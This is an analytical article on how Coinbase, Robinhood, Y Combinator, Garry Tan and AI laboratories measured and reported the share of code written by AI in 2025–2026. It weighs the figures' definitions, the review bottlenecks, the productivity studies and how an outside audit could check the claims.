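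To manage the risk, they worked with the security and privacy teams to develop a "repository sensitivity matrix", which sets out what a repository's owners must do before anyone can use AI tools on its code. Armstrong had said on Cheeky Pint that he didn't want people "vibe-coding systems moving money", and he acknowledged in his September post that some parts of the business couldn't use AI-generated code. The teams that adopted AI fastest were building the visible parts of the product, expanding their tests or working with less sensitive data. Productivity hadn't risen as much in low-level systems and the critical parts of the exchange, though AI may still have written some of the code there. Cesmat said that many of the engineers working in Go used Cursor, and if his 60% figure for TypeScript is right, about 40% of the AI code was in other languages.

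The second safeguard was review. Cesmat said that all code went through the same review and testing before release, whether a person or AI wrote it, and that AI should never be the last step between a feature and a customer. Review answers the critics only to the extent that reviewers do it well, and they had more and more code to read.

### Share and speed

On Syntax, the host Wes Bos asked whether Coinbase would now fire half its staff. Cesmat said "definitely not", explaining that writing code no longer held engineers back. A developer might now produce three pull requests a day, he said, but reviewing and testing them was as painful as ever. He compared this to feeding more wood into a chipper and creating a backlog further down.

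A hypothetical team writes 10 pull requests a day and has time to review 10. AI then doubles the team's output to 20 a day, but the team can still review only 10. It releases no more than before, and its review backlog grows by 10 a day. Meanwhile, AI's share of the team's code might have risen from zero to 50%.

As a remedy, Cesmat proposed automating 30–40% of reviewing, starting with the first round of comments and the routine repair of broken branches. This would speed up reviews, and people would still give the final approval. But Coinbase's answer to the security critics depends on careful human review, so the company would need to make sure reviewers didn't start trusting the AI's first pass too much.

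Cesmat also brought up METR's 2025 trial, in which AI made developers 19% slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools on a random selection of the tasks. The developers were free to ignore the tools, but Cesmat thought the trial had slowed senior engineers down by forcing them to use AI for everything.

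METR's later results are more favourable to AI. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less (METR 2026). Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the plausible range ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second. The true gain could also be much larger, because some developers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment, and AI may have helped those most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

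Taking 18% less time means finishing about 22% more tasks in the same hours. By contrast, the median respondent in a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

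## 2026: Higher figures and what outsiders could check

In 2026 Y Combinator and Coinbase gave higher figures, while Robinhood's executives reported other measures to investors. Paul Graham, who cofounded Y Combinator, asks the startups in each batch what percentage of their code AI writes. Graham (2026) wrote on X on 23 April that the answer had passed 75% "at least a year ago, maybe two".

Asking every batch the same question can reveal a trend even if every batch exaggerates. But Graham published only a threshold and a rough date. He didn't say whether 75% was an average, a median or an impression, or how many startups answered.

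If the 75% Graham recalled was an average, and the startups had reached it by April 2025, it helps estimate how much the rest of the Winter 2025 batch used AI. Y Combinator's survey results gave only the share of founders above 95%. Suppose that top quarter averaged 97.5%. The other founders would then have needed to average 67.5% for the whole batch to average 75%. If they had averaged 30%, the batch would have averaged only 47%. Graham's recollection therefore suggests that most of the batch relied heavily on AI.

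His earlier possible date, April 2024, is harder to believe. Anthropic launched its agent Claude Code ten months later, and Claude was then writing only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's production code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. New startups could have been well ahead of Anthropic, but they would have had to reach 75% largely with autocomplete and code copied from chatbots.

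### Coinbase's wider definition

Armstrong had wanted AI to write more than half of Coinbase's new code by October 2025, and he later said the share was "more than 50%". In July 2026 his colleague Rob Witoff said that 95% to 100% of the code was written "by or with" large language models.

The words "or with" can greatly increase the share of code attributed to AI, because an engineer who asks a chatbot how a library works and then types the code by hand has arguably written it with AI. In the invented 1,000-line project described earlier, the AI share was 40% by the narrowest count and 100% by the widest.

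By this definition, Coinbase might have been able to report a very high figure in early 2025. All its engineers had used Cursor by February, yet AI was writing only about 18% of new code in April. If most of them left autocomplete on, they were already writing most of their code with AI. The difference between Armstrong's 40% in September 2025 and Witoff's 95% therefore can't be read as a 55-point rise. AI's share very probably rose, but Witoff's figure doesn't show by how much.

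In an undated customer story, Cursor credits agents with creating 75% of all pull requests at Coinbase, where more than 2,400 developers use the editor. The agents' share of lines could be very different. If agents open 75 pull requests of 20 lines each and people open 25 of 200 lines each, the agents have written 23% of the lines, but they have written 97% if the lengths are reversed. On GitHub, pull requests with traces of AI were about 1.4 times as long as the others in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, Coinbase's 75% would correspond to about 81% of lines, if people didn't rewrite much of what the agents submitted.

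According to the same page, the average engineer had merged 55% more pull requests since the beginning of the year. An engineer who used to merge 100 would now merge 155. If agents also created 75% of the merged pull requests, they would account for 116 and the engineer for 39. More than half of the agents' pull requests would then have replaced ones that people or earlier tools would have produced anyway. A reader who sees only the 75% figure might think that agents had quadrupled the company's output.

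Even 55% may overstate the gain. Cursor says the average saving is seven hours of manual coding a week. In a 40-hour week, that would free enough time for about 21% more work. The rest of the increase could come from engineers running several agents at once, or from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

### Coinbase stops counting lines

By the time of Cursor's customer story, Coinbase had moved away from lines of code as a measure of productivity. "Every new line of code is a risk. We should not be incentivizing that," said Chintan Turakhia, a senior director of engineering. Cesmat and Venkatramani had begun the move in 2025, when they called AI's share of the code a stopgap and turned to token usage. Turakhia prefers to measure the time from an idea to a working feature in users' hands. His team had cut that time from 20 days to 1.8, and he wanted to reach four hours.

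This is a better measure of what customers get, and asking an agent for redundant tests doesn't improve it, though a team can still do so by choosing smaller ideas or reviewing the code less carefully. The 90% reduction in Cursor's headline applies only to some teams, and Cursor has a strong incentive to feature the most successful ones because it sells the editor.

Pull request counts are easier to inflate. Turakhia introduced "speedruns", 30-minute sessions in which every developer on the team has to release a pull request using Cursor. Early sessions produced 50 to 70 pull requests, and later ones regularly produced more than 500. The sessions may teach engineers a useful skill, but they also raise the number of pull requests and the agents' share of them, regardless of how useful the changes are.

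Turakhia also expects people to stop reviewing code line by line. That would be a large change from 2025, when Cesmat hoped to automate 30–40% of reviewing and leave final approval to people. In November 2026 Coinbase said that dedicated AI agents review every line before release, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Says AI Agents Review Every Line Before Code Deployment*. The statement doesn't rule out human review too.

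The claim that agents review every line describes only how much code they check. It would be more useful to know what proportion of serious faults they catch and how many reach customers. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may also miss the same kinds of mistakes. For a company that holds other people's money, how well the agents catch serious faults matters more than whether AI wrote 50% or 95% of the code.

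### Robinhood reports commits

On the April call recorded in Robinhood's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief financial officer, Shiv Verma, said that over 90% of employees used AI tools and that commits per engineer had reached a new high, up 50% since the start of 2025. Neither he nor Tenev updated the earlier 50% figure for AI-written code in their prepared remarks.

Verma described commits per engineer as a measure of how much code engineers successfully put into production. The measure is loose because commits vary in size. An engineer who goes from 10 commits of 100 lines to 15 commits of 60 lines has made 50% more commits but written 10% less code. Agents can also change how often engineers commit. Still, Robinhood can count commits directly from its repositories, which avoids the main difficulty in Tenev's estimate, deciding who wrote each line.

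The 50% rise in commits and the 50% AI share measure different things. Commits might stay flat even if AI writes half the code, or rise because of a new release process that involves no AI.

Verma also mentioned "nine-figure efficiency benefits", meaning at least $100 million, in engineering and customer support. He didn't say in those remarks how much came from engineering or how the company calculated the total. Most of it might have come from customer support, where a chatbot saves money by answering questions, without writing any code.

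Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that by July Verma was suggesting three business results investors could use to judge the company's progress: customers' net deposits, a combined measure of growth and profit margin, and the number of its businesses with annual revenue of $100 million. Robinhood's August blog post, *We're Turbocharging our Work with AI* (2026), described efforts to speed up reviewing, testing and fixing failed tests, as well as writing code. It named Claude Code among the company's tools, whereas Tenev had talked about Cursor and Windsurf a year earlier. To produce a comparable figure, Robinhood would need to combine any telemetry it had from those editors in 2025 with records from the newer tools.

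### An outsider inspects Tan's website

Garry Tan switched from citing percentages to citing lines of code. On 30 March 2026 he boasted on X that he and his agents were releasing 37,000 lines a day across five projects. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview on 1 April, he put the figure at 36,000 and called himself 90 times as productive as in 2013. If he was comparing lines of code, he would have written about 400 a day in 2013.

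Nobody could carefully review code at the 2026 rate of 37,000 lines a day. Reading that much in 16 waking hours would mean reading about 39 lines a minute, with no time left to decide what to build. Tan must therefore have relied on agents or tests to check much of the code, or trusted it without checking.

Gregorein, a Polish game developer and senior software engineer, checked what this process had produced on Tan's AI-focused blog by examining the code and network requests that anyone can see in a browser. He posted the results two days after Tan's boast. *Y Combinator's CEO says he ships 37,000 lines of AI code* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE, includes them.

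Opening the site triggered 169 requests to the server and downloaded 6.42 megabytes. Visitors received 28 test files, about 300 kilobytes in all, that only developers needed. Their browsers also loaded 78 JavaScript controllers, the code for features such as image generation and voice extraction, none of which the homepage used. The logo came in eight formats, one of them an empty file. Gregorein also found duplicated page content, a large text editor on a page that visitors could only read, and images without the descriptions that blind visitors rely on.

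Gregorein makes a strong case that the site was wasteful but a weaker one about the cause. Gregorein compares it with the homepage of Hacker News, Y Combinator's discussion site, which needs seven requests and 12 kilobytes. That page is almost all text, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. Two oversized images made up about 4 megabytes of the download on Tan's site, and Gregorein estimated that modern formats would have cut them to 300 kilobytes. More than half of the excess weight came from these images. A person could have made the same mistake without AI, although a careful reviewer would probably have caught it.

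Tests are useful during development, but visitors gain nothing from receiving them. If Tan's daily total included tests, as most line counts do, each of these test files would have increased it, and duplicated code would have increased it further.

Several engineers defended Tan. Elvis Sun, founder of the startup Medialyst.ai, argued that a developer's job is now to build systems in which agents watch the results and improve the code themselves. He claimed that Tan's agent would have fixed all these mistakes once it saw how people used the site. That is plausible for a slow page, since usage data can record visitors giving up, but less so for missing image descriptions, since a blind visitor who leaves looks much like any other in that data. Sun offered no evidence that such an agent was running on the site.

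The Fast Company article includes no reply from Tan, and TBPN Digest's summary of the interview doesn't mention Gregorein. Gregorein uses AI coding tools but objected to releasing their output without enough scrutiny.

His inspection tested only the quality of the front end, the part of a website that runs in the browser. It couldn't confirm or refute the figure of 37,000 lines a day, because a finished page doesn't show how many lines its author wrote, rewrote or deleted. It also couldn't establish what share of the code AI wrote.

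### What an outside check would need

Anyone could inspect the websites of Coinbase and Robinhood in the same way. At Coinbase, this would include some of the most relevant code, since Cesmat guessed that about 60% of the AI-written code was in TypeScript, the language of its website. But browsers normally receive web code in a compressed form, without the history that would show whether an agent or a person wrote each line. The systems that hold and move customers' money run on servers that outsiders can't see.

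Public repositories are better for this purpose because they preserve the history of changes. Tan's G Stack, a set of tools for working with coding agents, is open source, so a sceptic could count the lines added to it each day and look for agents' signatures. That would check one public project but not his total. Checking the 2025 company figures would require the private repositories and the coding tools' logs.

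An auditor with access to a company's code and logs could check its figure inexpensively by picking 1,000 changed lines at random from a given month and tracing each one through the logs. If 400 came from AI, the estimated share would be 40%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The auditor would first need a rule for counting lines that both an agent and a person had worked on, and the company would have to publish that rule for the result to mean much.

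None of the three 2025 figures came with an audit or a method detailed enough for others to repeat. Y Combinator didn't publish its questionnaire, Tenev was guessing, and Coinbase's blog post left out the formula. Robinhood's later statements to investors deserve somewhat more trust than a podcast remark, because a listed company can face legal action for misleading its shareholders. But financial auditors don't normally check how many commits engineers make.

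### The AI laboratories' figures

The best reason to believe in the upward trend is that it appears in several kinds of evidence. Coinbase's metric rose through 2025, traces of AI in public pull requests multiplied in early 2026, and the AI laboratories reported still higher shares of AI-written code. Each source has its own errors, but it is hard to think of one that would inflate all three.

The laboratories' figures also show how much the definition matters inside a single company. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, declined to give a percentage for Anthropic in October 2025. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by January 2026 he put the company's figure at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. Cherny said he hadn't made even a small edit by hand for more than two months. He may have generalised from his own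 team, since Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code.

In May 2026, the reported AI-written share of code merged into Anthropic's production codebase was more than 80%. Anthropic's leadership estimated the share at more than 90% with scripts and experimental code included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. If the shares were exactly 80% and 90%, the scripts and experimental code would have to make up at least half of the total, even if AI had written all of them.

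The same gap had appeared earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a prediction of 90% AI-written code had come true inside the company. When an interviewer pressed him, he narrowed the claim to many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that only a minority of teams had reached about 90% of merged lines and that the company average was more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. If these estimates are right, the share of merged lines later rose by about 30 points, while the broader share barely moved because it was already near its maximum. Witoff's "by or with" figure has the same weakness, since it can hardly rise further.

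Anthropic also reported that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code as before coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output from Anthropic's newest model, and the company thought the real number was a bit lower.

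Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits when other companies believe these figures, although its caveats make the figures more credible. Its engineers also have early access to its models and know them unusually well, so the company is a poor guide to a typical fintech firm. Nolan noted that companies outside the leading laboratories reported much lower shares, such as about 30% at Microsoft. But that figure dated from April 2025, and the 29% for Python functions that Nolan also cited was an estimate for the end of 2024. Comparing these older figures with Anthropic's from January 2026 makes the gap look wider than it probably was.

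Engineers may also do much of the work even when the AI share is high. If an engineer corrects an agent five times but types none of the final code, the AI share of that change is still 100%. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI said that people were "still central to AI development".
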